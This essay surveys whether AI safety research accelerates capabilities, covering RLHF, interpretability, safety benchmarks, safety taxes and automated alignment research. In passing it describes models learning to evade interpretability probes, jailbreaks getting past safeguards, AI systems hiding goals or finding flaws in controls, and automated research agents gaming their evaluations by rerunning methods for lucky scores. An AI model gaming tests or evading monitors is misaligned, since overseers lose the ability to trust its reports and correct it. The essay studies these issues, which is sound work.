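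They say capabilities research sometimes improves safety. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and also helps them cope with unusual inputs. Safety work can also improve capabilities. Training a model on users' preferences tends to make it more intelligent, because users prefer intelligent models. Truthfulness is a mixed goal because it combines accuracy, honesty and calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The whole field already works on accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

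They advise researchers to measure each new method on both its safety goal and ordinary tasks, such as recognizing images, and to report both results. They say a method should improve the balance between the two, and that cautious researchers should look for methods that barely improve general performance. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a program flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, but some methods improve detection while hardly changing accuracy.

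Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of safety problems can be studied now and that other people will build the stronger models anyway. This is good advice for an individual, but the "balance" between safety and capabilities is hard to use as a general rule, because the two scores have no common unit. If one method improves safety by 20 per cent and capabilities by 10, and another improves safety by 5 per cent and capabilities not at all, the second has the better ratio, although the first might prevent more accidents. Laboratory tests also can't measure what happens when a safer product sells better.

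### Training on human feedback

A pretrained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into an assistant in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this is 73 per cent.
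3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on this technique at OpenAI. He had written about the idea in 2015, when most researchers he knew thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that he could study its weaknesses, especially that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand.

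The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team to apply the technique to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019, which required building a lot of software for training such models. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the technique until it seemed ready for products. Others at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT and, in November 2022, ChatGPT.

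Christiano argued two months later that RLHF still had little effect on what AI companies earned. He said that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He later made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

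Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that at least half of its success came from RLHF. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2 to 5 per cent of the total.

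Christiano then estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go to companies that aim directly at AGI, and that the race between Google and Microsoft might matter a great deal. If at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's figures imply that the technique brought AGI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's figures imply much less, because he thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have attracted nearly as much attention.

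The evidence on this point is thin. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate its own most highly rated answers and the next with full RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement modest, though the two versions may also have differed in their data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed was trained without RLHF and which he called economically unviable. But that belief rested on an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed Bing's problems on careless training, since earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing's did. A third commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. This seems plausible, and if it is true, RLHF would matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product than a comparison of typical answers suggests.

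It is also unclear how soon others would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system. DeepMind had also presented a chatbot trained on human feedback, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had helped to build it. The early systems therefore all trace back to the same small group of people. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka doubted this, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against the work.

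A commenter in the same discussion argued that if others would have done the work anyway, the work could not have done any good either. Christiano replied that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner. That is a fair answer, but it applies to the harm too. He also conceded a better objection, that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had wanted RLHF early so that he could start on more advanced methods, but most of these did not work well with GPT-3 because they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

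RLHF is still the clearest case of safety research that made AI more useful, but even the higher estimate is that it brought AI progress forward by months through ChatGPT. Neither man's estimate covers reasoning models, which came later and also learn by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's safety teams were among the first to apply reinforcement learning to large language models. If their software and experience made reasoning models arrive several months earlier, that may have been a larger externality than ChatGPT.

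### Step-by-step prompting

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication but could often do it in a story. They wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, an early forum post, used a similar trick. "Amplify" is a term from Christiano's safety research for combining many small steps by a model into a more capable whole. Safety ideas therefore played some part, but most of the people involved were hobbyists.

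Several groups of academics later rediscovered the method, and Google researchers made it famous in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. With it, Google's PaLM model solved 57 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 18 per cent with ordinary prompts. Andy Matuschak points out in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that this research appeared 19 months after the paper on GPT-3, a model that had turned out to be much more capable than people thought. He concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

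The delay was real, but it probably slowed progress less than Conjecture thought. The technique helps large models much more than small ones, and it became popular around the time large enough models appeared. Asking a model to show its working is also a natural thing to try when you want it to solve mathematics problems.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning without needing the prompt. Developers reward a model for correct answers, and it learns to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The hobbyists had shown that written reasoning helps, but companies took more than two years after the technique became famous to discover how to train for it on a large scale.

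Safety researchers also contributed to this work in 2023, when a team at OpenAI trained one checking program on people's ratings of every step in a solution and another only on whether the final answer was right. The first was better at picking out correct solutions, and the team argued that the approach was also safer because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. At least one leading reasoning model didn't need this safety research. DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on final answers and reported in 2025 that rewarding individual steps had not worked well.

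### Interpretability and new designs

In 2022 interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will follow it again. A model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" once can use an induction head to predict "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". They argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

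Transformers use attention, which compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. State space models need less computation because they read a text in order and keep only a running summary, but they used to be worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks: recalling what had followed a special symbol, and recalling which value belonged to which key. They then designed a new component, H3, that could do both, and trained larger models on ordinary web text.

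| Design | Symbol task | Key task | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

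Here interpretability clearly helped designers find and fix a weakness, but the fix added little to the best models. The last two rows show that, with two layers of ordinary attention, the older design was almost as good as H3.

*Mamba* (2023) tested a later state space design on an induction heads task. A small model trained on sequences of 256 symbols solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to 1,048,576. This connection is weaker than H3's, because a test of a finished design is easier to replace than the idea behind it.

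*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treated H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect H3 or a related design called Hyena to make AI arrive much sooner. One commenter knew of earlier papers that credited interpretability with an improvement, but knew of no such improvement that had held up in larger models. That reply is now somewhat out of date, because AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention, partly to handle long texts more efficiently. But researchers were developing state space models before anyone described induction heads, so interpretability probably did little more than save them some trial and error.

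Another commenter argued that the field does net harm even if few of its findings have improved AI so far, because it has contributed just as little to alignment. They said capabilities researchers will usually benefit more from a new insight, since alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because a single workable approach to a hard problem may be worth a great deal, while one more solution to a problem that is easy because it has many solutions is worth little.

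*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends deciding case by case. Findings about how networks work in general might lead to better designs, so researchers would first share them with a small group they trust. They could freely publish low-risk work, such as another example of a known mechanism. According to the post, a few findings will probably have most of the effect, good or bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

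The researchers it consulted disagreed, largely about how good interpretability will become. Lucius Bushnaq thought that alignment requires understanding models well enough to write one like GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably also make models far more capable. Neel Nanda worried more about the damage secrecy would do to a young field. He thought researchers should usually avoid projects whose results would be harmful to publish. Stephen Casper noted that many methods for making models easier to understand also make them perform worse.

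In 2026 Goodfire used interpretability to train a model directly. Its paper *Features as Rewards* describes probes, small programs that detect signs of what a model "believes" in its internal activity. Goodfire rewarded the model based on the probes' readings and reports that it made fewer false statements, without unwanted effects on its other behaviour. Customers would pay for this improvement, so interpretability now has a more direct commercial use than it had in H3.

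*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* discusses a different problem. Training a model on the output of a detection method may eventually ruin the method, because the model can learn to produce good readings without becoming more truthful. Goodfire reports that its probes still worked as monitors after training, which is encouraging, but a more capable model under stronger training could still learn to evade detection.

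### Tests of dangerous abilities

Organisations such as AISI and METR test models for skills like hacking so that people know when those skills become dangerous. The same tests could help a developer who wants to train a model in those skills, because reinforcement learning requires tasks with a clear measure of success. Documented cases of this are hard to find, and the nearest example involves a test of knowledge rather than a dangerous ability.

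GPQA is a set of very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators intended it for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Companies now routinely quote GPQA scores when they announce new models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that GPQA ranks models in much the same order as ordinary capability tests. They argue that research on scalable oversight has often become a way of getting better answers to mathematics and science questions.

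Without GPQA, companies would have used some other difficult exam. Hendrycks himself led the creation of MMLU and MATH, two general tests that developers tried to beat for years. A popular test probably directs effort towards whatever it measures, but it is easy to replace, so losing any one test would have delayed progress very little. Tests of hacking are more of a concern because realistic ones are expensive to build. An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing its results but keeping the tasks private.

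The post on publishing interpretability research describes another problem, which it compares to leaking the answers to an exam. If researchers publish their tests for deception, companies may train models to pass them, and the models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. This would make the models look safer without making them more capable. The post recommends keeping some tests in reserve.

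### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* is the largest attempt to find out whether safety tests measure anything different from capability tests. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including reading, mathematics and medical questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
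2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounts for about 71 per cent of all the variation in scores, and each model's position on it is its general capability score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, turned so that a higher result always means safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation).

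The result is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. With five models, a safety test that swaps first place with second and fourth with fifth has a correlation of 80 per cent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 per cent low.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
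|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used for oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
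| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured general capability, and intuition did not reliably predict which ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended teaching models human values as a way to make them safer without also making them more capable in general. Yet ETHICS, a test Hendrycks had helped to create, measured almost nothing but general capability. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, which depends on general knowledge, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves.

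How closely a safety measure correlates with capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on language questions because it also rewards correct answers. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation on the same questions was 20.1 per cent.

These figures don't show that safety research made AI more capable, because they come from comparing different models, and larger models do better on many tests whether or not anybody worked on safety. MT-Bench had a correlation of 79.8 per cent with training computation alone. Suppose three models of increasing size score 40, 60 and 80 on both a capability test and a safety test, so that the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. If a new safety method raises the middle model's safety score from 60 to 75 and leaves its capability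 score at 60, the method has no externality, although the test looks like the worst kind in the table. The reverse is also possible, since a method for resisting jailbreaks might make a model better at everything.

To measure an externality, researchers have to apply a safety method to one model and test the model before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The correlations are more useful for deciding what to work on. If a safety score rises as models get larger, companies will probably improve it without help, so safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that remain or get worse.

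The strongest model in the sample published by Ren and colleagues is Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024. Current models are far more capable, and the rankings may have changed since. Greater capability still does not seem to make models resistant to jailbreaks, since simple tricks usually got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a much stronger model than Mixtral.

### Safer systems reach the market sooner

Safety research can also lead to dangerous AI sooner without raising any model's benchmark score. "Capability" can mean what a system is able to do or how well people can get it to do what they want, and most alignment research aims to improve the second. A manufacturer can't sell a household robot that cleans perfectly but occasionally injures a child. Once researchers make the robot reliable, the manufacturer can sell it and spend the income on developing a more capable one. Developers also use obedient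 models to help write their code, and they can use interpretability tools to find faults in a new system more quickly.

This route can do harm even when the research makes each system safer. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the risk of a catastrophe is below 5 per cent. If safety research reduces the risk from 8 per cent to 4 per cent, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 4 per cent risk from it instead of none. If the company would have released the system at 8 per cent anyway, the same research halves the risk. A company's limit is likely to be too high for everyone else, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not its owners or customers.

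Safety research does the most harm if AI failures come suddenly. When small failures give warning of large ones, research that removes the small ones usually reduces the large ones too. But a system might behave well until it becomes capable enough to cause a disaster. Research on everyday faults would then remove the embarrassing failures that had kept companies cautious, but not the worst danger. Companies would probably have fixed many of those faults anyway, because doing so is profitable. Theoretical safety research is less likely to happen without outside support, so more of its benefits, and of any harm, can be attributed to the people who do it.

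Christiano rejects the idea of slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and voters will resist new ones. The comparison is a convincing argument against deliberately keeping AI bad, but a less convincing one against a researcher who merely chooses a different safety problem. Christiano also doubts that visible faults would force companies to look for deeper solutions, because companies could hide most faults with cruder methods. Microsoft's handling of its Bing chatbot supports this point, since the company kept the chatbot on the market and merely shortened its conversations.

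### Methods that companies want to use

A safety tax is whatever a developer loses by making a system safe. If a method makes a system both safer and better, the tax is negative, and companies will adopt the method without laws or appeals to conscience. RLHF is the usual example. Every leading developer uses it or a similar method because customers prefer the result. On this view, capabilities externalities are partly an advantage, because companies will build more capable AI anyway, and it is better if the methods they use also make it safer.

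RLHF is a less convincing example than it seems, because it combines training in helpfulness with training to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a pretrained model has a usefulness of 50, helpfulness training raises it to 80 and refusals reduce it to 77. The finished assistant is much better than the original model, so the tax appears to be −27. But the developer could have stopped at 80, so the refusals have a positive tax of 3. Companies have a commercial reason to add the first part and need some other reason, such as their reputation or the law, to add the second. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

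Someone who copies a model's weights may gain by removing its refusals, as users did with Llama, but has no reason to remove training that makes the model better at its work. A safety method with a negative tax, meaning one that also improves the model's performance, would therefore be more likely to survive in copies and in competitors' products. Some researchers hope to achieve this by building concern for other people into how a model makes decisions, since understanding what others want would also make it a better assistant. So far this is mostly a hope, and a model can learn to understand people without caring about them.

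Even a truly negative tax would not guarantee that safe AI comes first. Suppose that a dangerous AI is ten years of work away and a safe one is twelve. A method that makes systems both safer and more capable might cut these times to nine years and ten and a half. Every company would be glad to use it, and the gap between the two systems would shrink from two years to a year and a half, but the dangerous one would still arrive first, a year earlier than before.

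## Whether a harmless AI could protect against a dangerous one

Every harm described so far depends on premise 1, that a harmless AI leaves other people able to build a dangerous one. The premise would be false if the harmless AI could stop them, and it would matter much less if the harmless AI helped everyone else withstand the dangerous one.

### Too weak or too powerful

A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't stop a company on another continent from training a dangerous model. To stop every such company, a system would have to find their projects and shut them down, probably against the will of several governments. That would be a large and hard-to-reverse change, so a system able to do it is disruptive by the definition used here, even if its goals are good. It would require as much trust as a singleton would. An AI powerful enough to protect against a dangerous one therefore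 seems too powerful to count as harmless.

This dilemma assumes that protection means stopping everyone else, but a system's danger depends partly on the defences it meets. A model that can exploit a thousand flaws in hospital software could cause a catastrophe while the flaws exist, but very little harm once somebody has fixed them. An earlier AI can help fix them without overpowering anybody. Mythos Preview did this for its selected defenders, though only against one kind of attack and only for a few months.

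People can also stop dangerous projects themselves and use AI only to find them, so that the AI doesn't make the final decision. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* imagines a company called Magma that wants its AI systems to be honest and to accept correction. These systems help governments and international bodies detect and defend against unaligned AI from less cautious developers. However, a government that can find and shut down every AI project in the world has much of a singleton's power, so people would have to trust the government instead of the AI.

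The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. His *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable, and can also speed up research that makes AI safe. Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely unless the second loop works nearly as well as the first, at least if the safety problem is fairly hard and nobody slows down.

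Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* explains how developers who are short of time might use the sweet spot. They would hand safety research and strategy over to AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Such systems might work more than 30 times as fast as people and would be less likely than cleverer systems to hide goals of their own. The AI systems would work out how to align their successors and whether to build them. The post tentatively estimates that, provided people have set them up well, these systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. It also warns that handing over in a hurry carries huge risks.

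Some critics doubt that AI could be capable enough to solve alignment without also being capable enough to outwit humanity. One thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that any amount of AI thinking that could do the first could also do the second, whether it comes from one brilliant system or a hundred thousand ordinary ones. The critic also expects companies to devote perhaps 95 per cent of their AI labour to capabilities, so safety would fall behind even if the two were equally hard. Others reply that models have so far improved at research faster than they have become inclined to misbehave or able to sabotage work secretly.

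Whether an AI can be capable enough to help protect against a dangerous AI without being dangerous itself probably depends on the job. Such an AI can clearly find flaws in software, since companies already use AI for this. Nobody knows whether one could align a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much intelligence that takes.

### Speeding up protective uses

In 2025 supporters of this middle course argued that people who worry about AI should put much more effort into its protective uses. They had three kinds in mind:

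- AI can help people understand their situation by forecasting new dangers, checking facts or working on hard moral questions.
- It can help rivals to agree, by searching for deals that all of them would prefer to a race. AI inspectors could then check that everyone keeps to the deal without leaking the secrets they see.
- It can work on particular dangers, for example through alignment research, better computer security, or systems that detect a new virus early.

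Forecasting may be one of the easier skills to train because, as Carlsmith notes in *AI for AI safety*, developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened and use the results to train and evaluate a model. Tools for reaching agreements carry more risk, because a small group could use them to seize power and because a machine that makes promises credible also makes threats credible.

Supporters propose speeding up protective uses of AI by collecting specialized training data, writing tests, building software around existing models and persuading companies to set aside computing power. They mostly leave out new learning algorithms, which would help dangerous uses as much as protective ones. They also point out that one group can speed up a protective tool on its own, while delaying a dangerous one often requires many others to agree.

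They expect to gain only weeks or months on tools that companies already want to sell, and perhaps years on neglected ones. Even a few months could matter if they change which technology comes first. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in month 28 and the defence against it in month 30. Extra work brings the defence forward to month 26. If the same work also brings the danger forward by one month, to month 27, the defence still comes first. If it brings the danger forward by three months, to month 25, the defence is still late and everyone has lost three months. (The dates are invented.)

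The supporters wanted about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to make this a focus immediately. One sympathetic reader thought 5 per cent was closer to right, because politicians and businesses would pay for good forecasting and negotiation tools anyway. That reader would concentrate on automated safety research, which is less profitable and for which safety researchers have useful training data, such as their own notes and drafts.

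### How the safety tax may change

The effort needed to keep AI safe may depend on how capable it is. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to be highest in the middle of AI's development:

| Stage | Safety tax | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, about as good as people at research and planning | Low | It would struggle to build a power base or run a secret laboratory, so it has few ways to threaten humanity's existence |
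| Mild to moderate superintelligence | Highest | It can do enormous harm, and AI may have automated capabilities research well before safety research |
| Strong superintelligence | Lower | Earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory, and countries will understand the dangers better |

Which research AI automates first matters because it changes the tax. Suppose a system needs one hour of safety work for every four hours of capabilities work, a tax of 25 per cent. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only five times, the capabilities work takes 0.4 hours and the safety work 0.2 hours, so the tax rises to 50 per cent. If the speed-ups are reversed, the tax falls to 12.5 per cent. A harmless AI can therefore leave the world better or worse protected, depending on which research it helps more.

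Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate at first because it is easier to measure. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the same point about the final test of success. Revenue or chip production can show whether capabilities research is working, but only fallible human judgement can show whether alignment research is. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, which may be impossible after an alignment failure.

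A commenter under *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* offers a counterargument, expecting future AI systems to do very well at tasks that take hours but still fail at tasks that take months. By then, capabilities research may consist largely of long tasks, while many areas of alignment could still progress through short ones. This is possible, but such systems would help most with alignment research that is easy to break into pieces, which may not be the most important kind.

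Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. The low safety tax on early AGI also refers only to existential risk from the system's own actions. Its users could do great damage much sooner, as the ease of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards suggests. If the picture is right, the years before the peak are the time to prepare agreements and automate safety research, and work that gets AI to the peak sooner leaves less time for both.

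### An experiment with automated researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of whether today's AI can do safety research, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick. For each fault, the experiment worked as follows:

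1. AI agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked that the program matched the paper and used no test questions and no answers from a stronger model.
3. The program trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
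4. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that rose from 60 to 80 out of 100 gained 20 of the 40 possible points, so it scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tests give an overall score of 0.4, the same as three scores of 0.4.

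The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Their best methods also improved the models on a test the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

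This contest was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. A comparison between AI runs is more informative. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 without one, so at least on these problems the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to start.

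Another test more closely resembled the situation people hope for, in which each AI aligns a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the finished model.

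A computer could test for all these faults, so safety research had the quick, clear feedback that usually gives capabilities research an advantage. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agents could handle questions that only human judgement can settle. It also didn't include faults that appear only after days of independent work, or test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues expect feedback on such faults to be slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

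The methods may also have impaired instruction following. Scores for it fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it used too few test questions to rule out drops of this size.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have done better. Nothing in the set-up is specific to safety, so a company could replace the safety tests with programming tests and use the same agents to make its models more capable.

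### Whether to speed up philosophical skill

*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have no known answer to check against and no agreed method. Philosophy is its main example, but many questions about AI safety are similar. In 2026, safety researchers disagreed about whether to deliberately make AI better at this kind of reasoning.

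Redwood Research wants AI to be able to do all safety work before it passes more dangerous milestones, and companies may neglect some of the skills this requires. People could then hand the work to weaker AI systems, which are less likely to be scheming and would have more time before other dangers arrive. Redwood acknowledges that making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, so it recommends concentrating on narrower skills.

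*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests to track progress. In the largest, a model rates arguments against positions in philosophy and AI risk, and its ratings score higher the closer they are to those of human experts. Another tests consistency. For instance, a model that gives a 30 per cent chance of a war shouldn't give 40 per cent to a war and a recession together. The third consists of 407 questions on decision theory, many about dealing with copies of oneself.

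Critics object that AI is bad at alignment research for many of the same reasons that it is bad at AI research. Its judgement is poor, and it is unreliable when nobody can check the answer. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a similar overlap between the two fields. If the most likely path to disaster is "slop", meaning work that looks good but isn't, researchers in both fields want AI that produces less of it. This shared interest might persuade companies to help, but it also makes it harder to speed up safety research alone.

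One researcher who works on these skills answered that the overlap is smaller than it looks. Developers can have a model attempt a mathematics or engineering problem a billion times and reward the one clever solution that works, but they have no reliable way to find the one good idea among a billion attempts at philosophy. A developer who wanted inventive AI engineers would therefore probably not start by training them on philosophy.

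The critics also worry that progress will spread beyond its target. Step-by-step prompting looked like a modest trick but later contributed to reasoning models, and training on logic puzzles has improved models at unrelated mathematics. Even if a skill stays narrow, a company could apply the same training technique to other skills. The researcher agreed that techniques usually generalize and therefore preferred to build datasets and tests. The researcher had often heard from capabilities researchers that philosophical data was too far from customers' tasks to help much. Similarly, one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating in Ainu but no better at debating in English.

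Much of the disagreement is about replaceability. The critics think it is inconsistent to say that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning and that this reasoning overlaps with capabilities, but that nobody can easily improve capabilities further. The researcher replied that outsiders can add little to general skills because companies already spend so much on them, but that companies have left easy gains in philosophy. This seems a good answer, since a small overlap would do little to speed up progress on skills that companies already train so hard.

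The researcher raised an uncomfortable consequence of this. Some skills that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the controls people place on AI, are far from anything companies train for. Outsiders who accidentally improved these skills could make a large difference because nobody else is working on them.

Finally, the critics think that trustworthiness is scarcer than skill. More capable models will probably become good at alignment research anyway, but nobody knows how to make them reliably honest, and mistakes in alignment research are hard to detect. The researcher replied that current models are aligned well enough for more skill to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. Both sides may be right, because skill limits how much AI can contribute while people still check its work, and trustworthiness matters more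 once people hand the work over.

Results from the index give each side some support. The scores of leading models have risen steadily since late 2024, which supports the view that these skills will come anyway. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 out of an achievable maximum of about 91, although the company's Fable 5 did better on many other tests. Conceptual reasoning is therefore not quite the same as general ability, but this one difference doesn't show that anyone can improve conceptual reasoning separately.

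One critic said they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of a method that improved a narrow skill in a language model and had no wider use. To look for an example, researchers could train a model on philosophical arguments and test it before and after on both conceptual reasoning and AI research. They would then try the same method with data about AI research. The main objection would fail if the philosophical training improved the model only at philosophy and the method also did little for AI research when used with AI research data. If either kind of training improved the model's AI research, the objection would stand. Neither result would show whether the model was trustworthy.

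### Safety that postpones failure

Even safety measures that work may do harm, according to an argument that starts from the opposite worry. The differential technology argument says that safety work may bring danger closer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), argue that safety measures push failure further away, and that this makes it worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument has four premises:

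1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year and a failure does damage equal to the square of the AI's power. A failure in year 3 would do 9 units of damage, but if a safety measure postponed it to year 6, it would do 36. The argument doesn't apply to most other kinds of safety. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous.

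Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies and find problems with all of them:

| Reply | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Safety can improve faster than the danger grows | Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and perfection gets harder the closer one comes to it, while causing damage takes no precision |
| People can limit the damage when AI fails | The same weaknesses apply, and some damage is irreversible |
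| A worse first failure teaches people more | The argument applies again to each later failure |
| AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe | Nobody can predict the benefits and harms well enough to rely on this |
| If the catastrophe is coming anyway, people should prevent smaller disasters on the way | It may not be certain, and AI that seems safe may attract funding that brings it sooner |

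One objection to counting on a stronger AI for stronger protection is that even if attack and defence were evenly matched on average, the balance would fluctuate, and the first time attack got ahead could be disastrous. The answer in the table's last row relies on the same mechanism as premise 3 of the differential technology argument, in which success draws in money and competitors.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. In the example, a measure with an 80 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether reduces the expected damage from 9 to 7.2, even though a failure it didn't prevent would be four times as bad. Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising over longer periods. If the risk starts at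 10 per cent and safety research divides it by three every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 14 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues have good reasons to doubt that risk can keep falling like this, but these don't establish that failure is certain.

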